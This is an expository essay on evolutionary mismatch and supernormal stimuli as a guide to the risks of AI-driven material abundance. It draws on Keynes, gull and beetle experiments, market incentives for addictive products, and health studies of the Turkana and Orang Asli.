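# Evolutionary mismatch as a guide to the risks of material abundance from AI

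## What evolutionary mismatch is, and why abundance raises it

Evolutionary mismatch is the harm a trait does when its environment has changed faster than the trait has. Medical researchers began using "mismatch" in this sense in the 1980s, but the economist John Maynard Keynes had already described a possible mismatch across a whole civilisation. Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that within a century the richer countries would nearly solve the economic problem, meaning the struggle for subsistence. He then asked what would become of people whose instincts had formed around that struggle.

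Keynes was writing during the Depression, which he thought his contemporaries had misread. He estimated that no period in the four thousand years before 1700 had been more than twice as comfortable as another, but that the average standard of life in Europe and the United States had since risen about fourfold. He calculated that capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply seven and a half times in a century, and he estimated that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year. He concluded that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. The economic problem might then be solved or nearly solved, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. His forecast requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

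Keynes worried that solving the economic problem would deprive people of their traditional purpose, because he thought evolution had shaped human impulses for solving it. He thought "with dread" of ordinary people having to discard, within a few decades, habits and instincts bred into them over countless generations. In the essay, which he reprinted in *Essays in Persuasion*, he also asked whether to expect a general nervous breakdown, of a kind he thought already common among the wives of the well-to-do. He regarded the idle rich as an advance guard who had mostly failed at living with plenty, though he offered no data on them.

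Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week, the best-remembered detail of the essay, in response to this worry, as a concession to instinct. He thought the "old Adam" would stay so strong for ages to come that everybody would need some work to be contented, and that three hours a day would be enough for most people. They would have to share the remaining work as widely as possible, and even that would only put off the problem "for a great while".

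He also split human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and he expected these to be satisfied sooner than most readers supposed. Relative needs are needs to be above other people, and he allowed that they may be insatiable, because the general level rises as everyone tries to exceed it. Economists now call the objects of relative needs positional goods. People value these goods, such as being the most admired, for rank, and nobody can make them plentiful for everyone.

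The essay's biology is loose. Natural selection does not give a species a purpose, and people inherited many separate drives, including those for food, sex, company, novelty and rank, rather than one big instinct for economic struggle that plenty would leave idle. Each drive responds to its own cues. Material abundance here means that AI and robots make most goods and services so cheap that few people need to work for them. Whether this would do harm depends on the drive, and the modern concept of mismatch is a way to examine each one separately.

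### What it takes to show a mismatch

Lloyd, Rao, Wilson and Sober (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, define a mismatch as a negative consequence that results when a trait (T) that evolved in one environment (E1) is placed in another (E2). E1 is the range of past conditions under which selection acted on that trait, so it differs from trait to trait and has no single place or date. Some genes that affect human appetite, for example, are so old that nematode worms share them. The trait need not have been useful in E1. Birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals, perhaps because fearlessness freed them for other activities, or perhaps only because nothing selected against it. Either way, fearlessness becomes disastrous when mammalian predators arrive.

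In *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, the philosophers Bourrat and Griffiths state the same idea as an inequality. Let W(E) be how well an organism with a given trait does in environment E. The organism is mismatched if W(E1) > W(E2), meaning it would have done better in the reference environment, E1, than it does in its actual environment, E2.

The formula doesn't specify what W measures. Bourrat and Griffiths find that researchers in evolutionary medicine consistently use biological fitness, roughly the number of descendants. Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why Evolutionary Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare*, also hold that only fitness should count, including the fitness of relatives who share one's genes. Lloyd and colleagues allow well-being as well, because a disease of old age may hardly affect fitness and still be worth curing. This choice affects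 what counts as a mismatch. For example, a contraceptive that lets people have fewer children lowers fitness, but most of its users are glad to have it. Well-being is the measure that matters when asking whether abundance would be good for people. Its drawback is that evolutionary theory can explain why a drive exists but cannot by itself show whether the person who has it is worse off.

To support a case of mismatch well, Lloyd and colleagues ask researchers to identify the population, the trait and how parents pass it on; to show what the trait did in E1; to show which feature of E2 causes the harm; and to trace a mechanism linking the trait to its outcome in both environments. Confirmation is a matter of degree, and the case gets stronger as more of these requirements are met. Their model example is aquatic insects that lay eggs on solar panels. The insects find water by the polarised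 light it reflects, and the panels reflect polarised light too. In 2010, Horváth and colleagues measured the reflections, gave insects a choice of surfaces, and then added white, non-polarising borders to the panels, which made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. This reduction is strong evidence that they had found the right mechanism.

Mismatch is harder to establish in people, as the human taste for sugar shows. The first step is to work out what selection favoured. Sweetness is a cue, a perceptible sign that once accompanied a benefit and that a drive responds to instead of the benefit itself. In fruit and honey, sweetness came with energy, so an animal that sought it out would have eaten better where calories were scarce. People also enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy, which shows that the drive follows the cue. But as Lloyd and colleagues point out, nobody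 can run the decisive experiment of producing a human who dislikes sugar and fat and seeing how that person fares in ancestral conditions.

What changed is the easy part. Manufactured sugar is cheap, and it is in a large share of what shops sell.

The difficult part is showing that the change causes the harm. People who eat a lot of sugar run higher risks of obesity and diabetes, but over the same period diets also gained fat and refined starch, and work became sedentary. Comparisons with people who still eat largely pre-agricultural diets help a little. Almost everyone on a modern Western diet has some fatty deposits in the arteries, and Lloyd and colleagues report that the most afflicted people in the Trobriand Islands of Melanesia resemble the least afflicted Westerners. But Trobriand and Western diets differ in far more than sugar. The evidence that the taste for sugar is a mismatch is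 therefore good on the first two counts but incomplete on the third, and completing it would require trials that vary one element of the diet at a time.

Diabetes also has rival explanations, which involve different kinds of mismatch. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that human genes suit a leaner diet than the modern one, an evolutionary mismatch that would affect anyone with those genes. Thirty years later Nicholas Hales and David Barker proposed that a fetus with an ill-nourished mother develops a body suited to lifelong scarcity, and that the person later falls ill if food is plentiful instead. Bourrat and Griffiths call this a developmental mismatch, because the body prepared within a single life for conditions that did not come. The standard evidence comes from the seven-month famine that the German occupiers imposed on the Netherlands near the end of the Second World War.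 People who were in the womb during the famine later had more diet-related disease than those born earlier or later, although many empirical questions about the hypothesis remain open.

An evolutionary mismatch lasts until the genes or the surroundings change, whereas a developmental mismatch like the Dutch one should fade once mothers and children live under the same conditions. A rapid move to material abundance could produce both, so problems among adults who grew up expecting scarcity would be poor evidence of how their grandchildren will fare. Children can also face a mismatch of their own. Lloyd and colleagues give the example of Romanian orphanages, where paid staff raised abandoned children by a regimented routine unlike anything in the species' past, and the children suffered lasting damage to intelligence, language and attachment.

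### Drives that stop and drives that do not

Abundance alone is often harmless. Tap water costs next to nothing in rich countries, and very few people drink enough of it to make themselves ill. Thirst fades within minutes of drinking, before most of the water has reached the blood. Similarly, households that can afford any temperature still set the thermostat to a comfortable one. This weakening of a drive once a person has met it is called satiation. Where satiation is strong, removing the limit on supply does little more than end the shortage.

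Other drives have weaker brakes. A full stomach stops a meal, but a new dish can restart it. Curiosity has no obvious point at which a person has had enough. The desire for rank cannot be satisfied while others are competing, which was Keynes's point about relative needs. A plausible hypothesis, which still needs evidence, is that brakes could evolve only where excess was a regular danger. Too much water or heat could always kill, but probably few of our ancestors were harmed by too much honey or flattering attention.

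The point at which people stop seeking more of a reward can also move. Yong and Kanazawa draw on adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge each experience against a neutral level set by earlier ones. After a run of stronger rewards, the old reward feels weaker, so someone who satisfies a drive every day may need more next year to get the same effect.

Experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues, from the late 1980s on, suggest that people don't necessarily enjoy what they keep reaching for. They worked with rats, which lick their lips in a characteristic way when something tastes good. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain pathways would starve beside a full dish, yet they licked their lips normally when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, by contrast, made rats eat greedily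 without showing more signs of pleasure. Berridge called the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure taken in it "liking". The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly separate brain systems, so a product can increase wanting without increasing liking. Counting how often people return to a product therefore measures how much they want it, which may differ from how much they like it.

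Mismatch can come from the removal of a limit, when something scarce becomes plentiful without anyone having designed it to be hard to resist. It can also come from a tuned stimulus, a product that people or an algorithm have adjusted to draw more of a response. Extreme tuning produces a supernormal stimulus, an artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural thing it imitates. Sugar sold by the bag is mostly a case of a removed limit, whereas a snack is tuned if its maker tested forty recipes and kept the one people found hardest to stop eating. Most real cases are mixtures, but the proportions matter a good deal for AI. If plenty alone causes the harm, then distributing AI's output with good intentions would cause it too. If tuning causes most of the harm, the outcome depends on what the people who run the systems have reason to maximise. AI also makes tuning cheaper and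 can tailor it to each person.

Four questions therefore bear on any past case that someone offers as a warning about abundance.

1. Did removing a limit do the harm, or did someone tune the stimulus?
2. Does the drive have a stopping point?
3. What share of the people exposed came to harm? An average can hide a small group in serious trouble, or make a slight effect on everyone look like a catastrophe.
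4. What reduced the harm? Some mismatches have cheap repairs. Dark-skinned people who move to cloudy latitudes may make too little vitamin D, and a supplement corrects it. Spectacles do the same for eyes that grew up indoors.

### Objections to mismatch explanations

The oldest objection to mismatch research is that nobody knows enough about ancestral environments. The psychologist John Bowlby introduced the phrase "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" in the 1960s, and some later writers used it as though it meant a particular way of life on the African savanna. Critics such as the philosopher David Buller replied that a species may occupy many environments while a trait evolves. Bourrat and Griffiths answer that working researchers use the phrase more modestly, for a set of quantities in a model of selection, averaged over the environments that mattered for one trait. Researchers studying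 adaptation to high altitude, for example, try to establish which populations lived at which altitudes and for how long. The method is most reliable when a condition stayed roughly constant through human evolution and then changed in a documented way, as when rich countries got rid of intestinal worms.

By that standard, only some claims about abundance are well supported. None of our ancestors had unlimited refined sugar, or a conversational partner who answered within seconds at any hour. We are much less certain how fiercely they competed for rank or how many strangers they met in a year, and both surely varied from place to place.

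A sharper objection is that novelty is easy to assert after the fact. Almost everything about modern life is new, so it is easy to find something new to blame when things go wrong. Lloyd and colleagues reply that a "just-so story" is another name for an untested hypothesis, and that evolutionary hypotheses are as testable as any. With hardened arteries, for instance, an investigator can compare mismatch with infection, ageing, or a side effect of an otherwise useful trait, because each explanation predicts something different. Yong and Kanazawa add the condition that the bad outcome must follow from something new in the environment.

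That condition is too weak on its own, because a mismatch explanation has to get the size of an effect right as well as its direction. One of their own examples shows the problem. They suggest that microwave ovens contribute to obesity, because people who eat cold food must spend energy warming it to body temperature. Warming a kilogram of food from 5°C to 37°C takes about 32 kilocalories, between one and two per cent of what an adult eats in a day. The oven is new and the mechanism is real, but the effect is far too small to explain much of the obesity.

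The most interesting objection comes from Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*. They accept that every species lags somewhat behind its environment, since selection takes time, but deny that modern humans lag unusually far. Organisms build much of the world they live in, a process known as niche construction, and they generally build it to suit themselves. Termites, for example, build mounds with thick walls that keep their larvae within a narrow range of temperatures whatever the weather. Humans do the same on a vast scale and can pass on improvements by teaching. On this view, houses, clothes and cities let humans live in the Arctic even though they evolved in the tropics. Where culture fails to close a gap, they argue, genetic change follows fairly quickly. Dairy farming, for instance, spread first as a cultural practice, and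 genes that let adults digest lactose then became common among the herding peoples.

This is a persuasive correction to talk of helpless Stone Age brains, but it is less reassuring about AI than it might seem, partly because adaptation is slow. In the case of milk, "quickly" means some thousands of years, and selection worked through some people leaving more children than others, which hardly anyone would choose as a remedy. Culture changes faster, but Lloyd and colleagues note that cultural change also takes time and is not always adaptive.

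Laland and Brown expect niche construction to benefit the constructor, at least in the short term, as when termites build the mound they live in. But the firm that designs a slot machine does not usually play it, and its interests can diverge from the player's. Laland and Brown's argument therefore applies well to houses and rather poorly to tuned stimuli such as slot machines. If the argument is right, harm should shrink as people learn, provided they control their own surroundings, so a record of what reduced harm in earlier cases is a partial test of it.

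### Whether technology can fit evolved motives

Two papers in the same issue of *Evolutionary Behavioral Sciences*, which share an author, differ on whether new technology can suit the people who use it. Yong and Kanazawa take the pessimistic view. They define an evolutionary match as a change that solves an adaptive problem people could not otherwise have solved, without creating any new problem. They grant that most important inventions begin as matches but argue that few, if any, remain so.

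They give three reasons. The first is oversupply. Societies build solutions for the people least able to manage alone, and everyone else then gets more than they need. Supermarkets can feed people who could never hunt or farm, but they overfeed the average shopper. The second is hyperstimulation, where makers improve a product until it triggers a drive more strongly than anything natural did. The third is hypostimulation, where a convenience leaves some capacity unexercised, as cars do with walking. People respond to each new problem with another invention, so the house leads to the sofa, the television and finally the remote control. They add that it is difficult to leave this cycle alone, since someone who quits a social media platform while friends remain on it suffers a loss that they would avoid if enough people left together.

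The mechanisms are useful, especially oversupply, which describes a harm that can arise without anyone intending it. But the claim that matches are almost nonexistent depends heavily on the definition. If an invention counts as a match only when it creates no new problems, no important invention will qualify, and Yong and Kanazawa explicitly say that the severity of the interference does not matter. They count modern medicine as a mismatch, partly because it keeps alive people who would have died in earlier conditions. Readers who care about well-being will want to weigh the benefits against the harms, and by that measure vaccines, heating and clean water look like lasting successes.

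Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, apply the framework to AI, with more mixed results. They review five evolved motives (protecting oneself, finding a mate, keeping a mate, gaining status and belonging to a group) and find that AI serves some goals and frustrates others, sometimes within the same motive. For finding a mate, AI can help a shy person write a better dating profile. It can also fill a dating app with faces of people who don't exist, which makes the supply of partners look larger than it is, and give a fraudster a convincing fake face for a video call. For keeping a mate, they cite work suggesting that exposure to attractive alternatives weakens commitment, but also an experiment in which people who flirted with a virtual character afterwards desired their real partners more.

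Lim and colleagues also distinguish two ways a cue can go wrong. In a forced mismatch, an organism has new surroundings forced on it and the old signals disappear or change, as when street lights confuse insects that steer by the moon. In a hijacked mismatch, an organism prefers a new stimulus, such as manufactured sugar, to the one its drive evolved to respond to. An AI system could cause a forced mismatch by flooding people with more social information than they can sort, or a hijacked mismatch by offering company that they prefer to human company.

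The review contains no new data, and the flexibility of its predictions is somewhat worrying. It explains distrust of a humanlike machine as a response to a perceived outsider, and fondness for one as a response to a perceived companion. Both reactions occur, but a theory that predicts both needs to specify in advance when each will appear. The review also describes early humans as living mostly in small egalitarian bands on the savanna, which is the sort of single setting that critics of the ancestral-environment idea object to. Still, "some motives, under some designs" is a better starting point than "always in the end", because evidence can count against it.

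### The limits AI has removed by late 2026

Some of the relevant scarcities are already gone. Since generative AI reached the public in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get competent text on demand, and later pictures and songs. Conversation may be the largest change, because throughout human history a patient listener was another person with limited time, and a chatbot has no such limit.

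Paid digital work is going the same way, though less completely. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agents' work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 working at high effort, and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. The index covers only work that can be delivered online, and it doesn't measure what share of jobs AI could do.

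AI has done much less to provide the material goods Keynes had in mind. He told his readers to think of houses and transport, and he expected farming, mining and manufacture to need a quarter of the human effort they then took. In late 2026, food, housing, energy and the physical care of children and the old still take human labour, and robots have not made them nearly free. Cheap digital work also doesn't give an income to the people who used to do it. This is roughly the reverse of the order Keynes expected. He thought subsistence would become easy first, leaving people to work out what to do with themselves. AI has begun by supplying words, faces, music and company, the cues that social and sexual drives respond to, while most people still have to earn a living.

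Material abundance doesn't make rank easier to come by, and AI may even make it harder. Lim and colleagues observe that satellite navigation let newcomers compete with taxi drivers who had spent years learning a city, and that chatbots now do something similar for marketing copy and computer code. When everyone can use a tool in place of a skill, the skill no longer sets anyone apart, so people who relied on it for status have to find something else that is still scarce.

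## Supernormal stimuli in animals and people

The idea of a supernormal stimulus comes from research on birds. Around 1950 the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that newly hatched herring gulls pecked more at a painted rod than at a model of a parent's head. Writers on human problems have since borrowed the term freely, usually without mentioning how large the effect was in the gulls.

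### Gull chicks and model beaks

A herring gull chick gets food by pecking at the red spot near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate. Tinbergen's team showed chicks a series of slightly altered model heads and compared how much the chicks pecked at each. Long, narrow bills drew more pecks than normal ones. Chicks pecked most at an object that hardly resembled a gull, a long, thin, pointed red rod with three white bands near the tip.

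Textbooks also credit Tinbergen with showing that chicks prefer a red spot to spots of other colours. In his first data, which he published in Dutch in 1948, the chicks pecked most at a black one. Tinbergen blamed his method, because he had shown the red-spotted model more often than the others, and he later adjusted the figures. His accounts changed further over the years, until they described an experiment he had never carried out, in which each model was shown equally often. The biologist Carel ten Cate noticed the discrepancies in Leiden, where Tinbergen had left his data sheets, as ten Cate's former doctoral student Machteld (2013) recounts.

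Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (*Tinbergen revisited*, 2009) ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red spot more often than the others, it again did not come first, because the chicks lost interest in it more than in the other models. When they showed every model equally often, red came first. Tinbergen was therefore right that the chicks prefer red, although he had misdescribed his experiment.

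That replication tested only the ordinary preference for red, not the rod. Tinbergen and his co-author Perdeck had run no statistics on the rod. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, compared it with a model of an adult's head, using chicks of a closely related species. The rod drew 21.7 pecks per 30 seconds and the head 17.1 in the first experiment, and 20.9 and 10.4 in the second. In the third, the figures were 22.0 and 20.1, a difference that could easily be chance. The chicks in the third experiment also saw four models that each had three of the rod's four special features, and Ross-Smith suggests that these excited the chicks so much that they pecked more at everything. The supernormal effect is real, but its size ranged from roughly nothing to a doubling of the pecking rate.

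Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the model head one at a time. White rings added 6.7 pecks per 30 seconds, an all-red bill 3.5, extra length 0.6 and thinness 0.1. These sum to about 11, close to the full rod's advantage of 10.5. The chicks seem to respond to each cue separately, and the effects add up, so an object can draw more pecks than a gull's head without looking like one.

It is less clear what the rod exaggerates, and the question was still open some sixty years after the rod's effect was discovered. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled a parent's bill seen from below, but Ross-Smith's model of that view drew no more pecks than the ordinary side view. Gulls' bills also lack the rod's white rings. Gulls do feed their young reddish, segmented worms, so the rod may be an exaggerated worm. This fits with earlier experimenters' observation that chicks peeped at model heads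 but were fairly quiet while pecking at rods. Ross-Smith could not exclude a third possibility, that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

### Model eggs and beer bottles

Tinbergen reported similar preferences for unnatural eggs in oystercatchers, greylag geese and gulls. His pupil Gerard Baerends tested gulls in a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, using about two hundred fake eggs, according to a University of Groningen account of his work. A gull will roll a stray egg back into its nest, so Baerends and his students could offer a bird two models and see which one it retrieved.

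The models ranged from half to twice the length of a real egg, and the birds generally preferred larger ones. They also showed a weaker preference for the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the biggest models. The university's account plays down colour and speckling, but in their full 1982 results the researchers also reported preferences for green backgrounds and for many small, dark speckles. A densely speckled green egg, one and a half times the size of a real one, was clearly supernormal. Each feature seemed to contribute separately, as with the chicks.

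Scientists made the stimuli in these experiments, but the best-known case from the wild involves litter. In September 1981 two entomologists in Western Australia saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* explains that males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the females, which are large, brown and flightless. The entomologists set four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the entomologists removed it. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) adds that one male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

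Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflected from its small bumps triggered the males' sexual behaviour. Beer was not the attraction, since the bottles had long been dry. Their two-page note is good evidence that the males stayed on the bottles, but its explanation is only a plausible guess. It also doesn't establish that the population suffered. Nobody designed the bottles to attract beetles, so the case shows that an object can be a supernormal stimulus by accident.

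### Why a preference can peak outside the natural range

Natural selection can adjust a response only to stimuli that ancestors met. In a colony with no giant eggs, a gull that prefers larger eggs without limit behaves the same as one that prefers larger eggs only up to the normal maximum, and raises the same number of chicks. Selection therefore doesn't act against the unlimited preference, which stays hidden until the gull encounters a giant egg. Ross-Smith lists several such hidden preferences. For instance, female least auklets favour males with crests, though no male of their species has one.

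Learning can produce a similar result within one lifetime. Suppose an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one stimulus but not for responding to another that is slightly different in, for example, size or wavelength of light. The animal may then respond most to a stimulus it has never seen, which differs from the unrewarded one in the same direction as the rewarded one does, but by more. Psychologists call this peak shift.

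A standard explanation uses two overlapping curves. Say that a 50 mm disc brings food and a 40 mm disc does not. The animal acquires a tendency to approach, strongest at 50 mm, and a weaker tendency to hold back, strongest at 40 mm. Both spread to neighbouring sizes. With invented but reasonable numbers, the net response to a disc of size x is

100 × exp(−(x − 50)² / 200) − 60 × exp(−(x − 40)² / 200)

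| Disc size (mm) | Approach | Holding back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| 45 | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 50 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 55 | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 60 | 61 | 8 | 53 |
| 70 | 14 | 1 | 13 |

The animal responds more strongly to the 55 mm disc than to the 50 mm disc that brought food, because the larger size slightly weakens its tendency to approach but greatly weakens its tendency to hold back. The response peaks at about 53.5 mm. Natural selection could produce the same bias as the experimenter's training if the animal's ancestors often had to tell a valuable object from a smaller, worthless one. Some researchers think peak shift and inherited supernormal responses are essentially the same phenomenon.

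The table also shows the response collapsing at 70 mm, and real animals behave similarly. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the striped rod, pecks per 30 seconds rose from 13.3 at 1 mm to 18.6 at 3 to 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. A preference can lie outside the natural range and still have a limit. Getting a response stronger than the peak requires adding a different cue, such as the white rings.

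### When animals escape

With experience, some animals respond less to false stimuli. Ten Cate's chicks lost interest in a red spot that they saw too often. Ross-Smith found that among chicks taken from wild nests, the youngest pecked readily at flat cardboard heads, while older ones preferred realistic heads, probably because they had learned what their parents looked like. But experience can also strengthen the response, as with gulls that had incubated odd model eggs and tended to choose those models afterwards. Learning seems most likely to help when the false stimulus visibly fails to provide the expected benefit and the animal can compare it with the real thing.

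Avoidance can also limit the response to an exaggerated stimulus, as with the gulls' apparent fear of very large eggs. Selection can eventually remove a harmful response too, but only if the error is common and reduces breeding, and if individuals have heritable differences in how they respond. Herring gulls have been under little pressure to evolve precise egg recognition. In some Washington State colonies of a related gull, up to a tenth of nests contained pebbles or other round objects, which the birds rolled back in if someone took them out.

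Changes in beer bottle design may have helped the jewel beetles. Later bottles are mostly darker and lack the bumps. According to an unconfirmed local rumour, one brewery changed its design to spare the beetles.

Whether a trap lasts also depends on who gains from it. A cuckoo chick has a large, colourful gape and an intense begging call, and several studies (though not all) suggest that these stimulate its foster parents more than their own young do. A stronger response gets the cuckoo more food at the hosts' expense, so selection on cuckoos favours a stronger signal. Gull parents, by contrast, gain nothing from stimulating their chicks as much as possible. White rings on the bill would make the chicks peck harder, but Ross-Smith points out that this would waste their energy and might keep them pecking at the bill when they should turn to the food. A company that charges for attention by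 the hour is more like the cuckoo than the gull.

### Extending the idea to people

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett made the broadest case for human supernormal stimuli in her book *Supernormal Stimuli*. In her own summary, which a blog reposted as *Supernormal Stimulus & Primal Urges* (2022), she applies the concept to "most areas of modern human woe". She argues that other animals mostly meet these stimuli when an experimenter builds them, whereas people make their own. Her examples include candy, pornography, stuffed animals and atomic bombs. She considers learning to recognise a supernormal stimulus the most important step towards resisting it.

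The idea remains popular. The Danish biotech researcher Nicklas Brendborg makes a similar case in *Super Stimulated*, and Gulf Today's *How to calm down an overstimulated brain* (2026) presents it as a reason to stop treating overindulgence as weakness. *I Am a Fake Loop* (Hendlin, 2018) extends the concept to advertising, which it describes as mimicry that people practise on their own species and that eventually deceives the advertiser too.

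Barrett's list is too long for one explanation. Experimenters had to count responses to both the gulls' rod and a natural stimulus to show that the rod was supernormal, and they had to vary one feature at a time to learn why it worked. Some human cases could meet this standard. Sweetness is measurable, and a candy bar can be compared with the natural range found in fruit. Ross-Smith also cites experiments in which people preferred exaggerated versions of certain physical features. But it is hard to say which cue an atomic bomb exaggerates or which response to it could be counted. A writer who calls a product supernormal because it sells well can't then use that label to explain the sales.

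Few studies have directly measured people's preference for supernormal stimuli. *Measuring Preference for Supernormal Over Natural Rewards* (Goodwin, Browne and Rockloff, 2015) introduced a questionnaire that separately scores the pleasure people expect from each kind of reward. A follow-up, *Rash impulsivity predicts lower anticipated pleasure response* (Goodwin, Browne and colleagues, 2016), linked rash impulsivity to less anticipated pleasure and to a preference for supernormal rewards.

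The scale helps identify who is drawn to such products, but it can't establish that the products are supernormal, because its items were sorted on that assumption. It also records expected pleasure, which may differ from both how strongly people pursue a product and how much they enjoy it. A closer human equivalent of the gull experiments would vary one cue, such as how quickly or how flatteringly a chatbot replies, and count how often people chose the chatbot over a friend.

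### Whether competition keeps making products stronger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer better known for his work on the dangers of AI, applied the concept to markets. *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with reports that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest. Yudkowsky argued that competition gives each game maker a reason to make its game a little more addictive than its rivals', even when this harms the customers it needs to keep paying. A game 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. No equally strong incentive makes products healthier, because people can't taste healthfulness.

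The 5 and 50 per cent figures are illustrations, and he offered no sales data. He also relied on the theory that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy, which was respectable in 2007, but large replications have since found little or no such effect. His main argument doesn't depend on that theory, because it requires only that some buyers choose the more tempting product.

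Readers who replied to *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* objected that buyers also want restraint. People who find candy too tempting can choose a workplace without a candy machine, and in theory a supermarket could attract them by hiding its sweets. One keen gamer had never bought *World of Warcraft* for fear of becoming addicted, and argued that a game would lose sales if enough people felt the same. Another commenter said that economists keep finding in their models that such self-control devices are good enough, unless people underestimate their own weakness. Others replied that people clearly do underestimate it, since treatment for addiction usually begins with admitting the addiction.

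In *Surviving desire*, Burnham and Phelan (2020) trace self-control problems to evolution and classify the strategies people use against them. Gyms and website blockers show that there is a market for such strategies. It remains uncertain whether this demand for restraint can discipline the seller of the tempting product, and this depends a good deal on how the seller charges.

Suppose a game has 100 players, 90 of whom play for one hour a day and 10 for ten hours. A more compelling version drives away 20 of the light players and raises the heavy players' time by 30 per cent, so total play rises from 190 hours a day to 200. Revenue rises by about 5 per cent if the maker is paid by the hour, or by advertisers for time on screen, but falls by 20 per cent if every player pays the same subscription. Yudkowsky's own example, *World of Warcraft*, charged a subscription, so its cautious customers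 had more influence than they would have had if it were paid for by the hour or by advertising.

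## Food: what happened when calories became cheap

In Europe and North America, calories became cheap over several generations, while much else was also changing. Other societies are going through the same change within a single lifetime. There, researchers can compare people who still herd or forage with people of similar ancestry who buy their food in towns.

### Two peoples in transition

The Turkana of north-west Kenya traditionally lived as nomadic herders and got about 80 per cent of their diet from milk, meat and blood. The Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia, lived by foraging, shifting cultivation and trade in forest products. Roads, wage work and shops have transformed life for some families in both populations and barely changed it for others. *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health* (Watowich, Arner and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,692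 Turkana and 1,119 Orang Asli adults across this range of lifestyles.

The researchers devised ten scales to describe how people lived, and used seven of them in both populations. The market diet scale measured how much sugar, salt and cooking oil people consumed. Others covered traditional foods, type of work, schooling and language, and household goods. An urbanicity scale scored each settlement on factors such as population density, electricity, sewage, telephones and schooling. They then tested how well each scale predicted sixteen measures of metabolic health, including waist size, body fat, cholesterol, blood sugar and blood pressure.

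In both populations, people with less traditional lives had larger waists, more body fat and more fat in the blood. Among the Turkana, they also had higher blood pressure and blood sugar. On average, urbanicity and material wealth predicted health best, while the scales for diet and type of work did worst. The ranking was similar in Kenya and Malaysia, and in men and women. Watowich and colleagues had expected market diet to be the best predictor of most of the health measures. Diet did better on some measures, and among the Turkana it was one of the two best predictors of blood fats.

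Watowich and colleagues suggest that infrastructure such as electricity stands in for influences on weight that they did not measure, including physical activity and the number of years a family has had access to shops. Orang Asli in more urban places reported less change in their use of oil and sugar since childhood, as one would expect if these foods had reached them earlier. Measurement probably matters too, because a proxy measured well can easily predict an outcome better than a cause measured badly. The diet scales relied on what people remembered eating in an average week, whereas it is easy to see whether a house has a tap.

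The study also observed each person only once, so it can't show that anyone's health worsened after moving to town. Wealthier or less active people may have been more likely to move. Still, it comes closer to isolating the effect of environment than a comparison of Trobriand Islanders with Westerners, because the people at both ends of the gradient are genetically similar.

In *Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient*, Kraft, Wallace and colleagues (2026) tested the most obvious of the unmeasured causes, how much people move. They asked 1,075 Orang Asli adults in 34 villages to wear a motion sensor on the wrist for a week. Median daily steps ranged from about 5,000 to about 15,000 across communities. The gap was widest in old age. At 75, people in the most urban places took an estimated 3,600 steps a day, compared with 11,500 in the least urban.

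More active people were healthier in all kinds of settlement. But the researchers estimated that differences in activity accounted for little of the link between urban living and poor health, with a median of 4.1 per cent across the health measures and a maximum of 21.6 per cent. If urban living went with a waist 10 cm larger, for example, a median share would mean that activity accounted for about 4 mm of the difference. One reason is that activity is only loosely related to urbanisation. Some townspeople do exhausting work on plantations, and some remote villagers own chainsaws and motorbikes. A week of monitoring is also only a rough guide to years of activity, so the true share may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher for inactivity to be the main explanation.

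A population does not move from scarcity to plenty all at once. *The effects of lifestyle change on indicators of cardiometabolic health* (Swanson, Bethancourt and colleagues, 2023) studied 225 adults among the Daasanach, herders in northern Kenya who have only recently begun to settle near markets. Those who lived closer to a market had higher blood pressure, and those with more wealth and status had more body fat. Yet 56 per cent of the women under 40 were underweight. Food is still scarce for many Daasanach, and a general surplus of calories can hardly explain high blood pressure in so thin a population.

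### The thrifty genotype

In 1962, James Neel proposed the thrifty genotype hypothesis to explain diabetes. He suggested that some people carried genes that raised their insulin levels and helped them store fat when food was plentiful. These people would survive famines more often and leave more children. Where famine never comes, the same genes would lead to diabetes.

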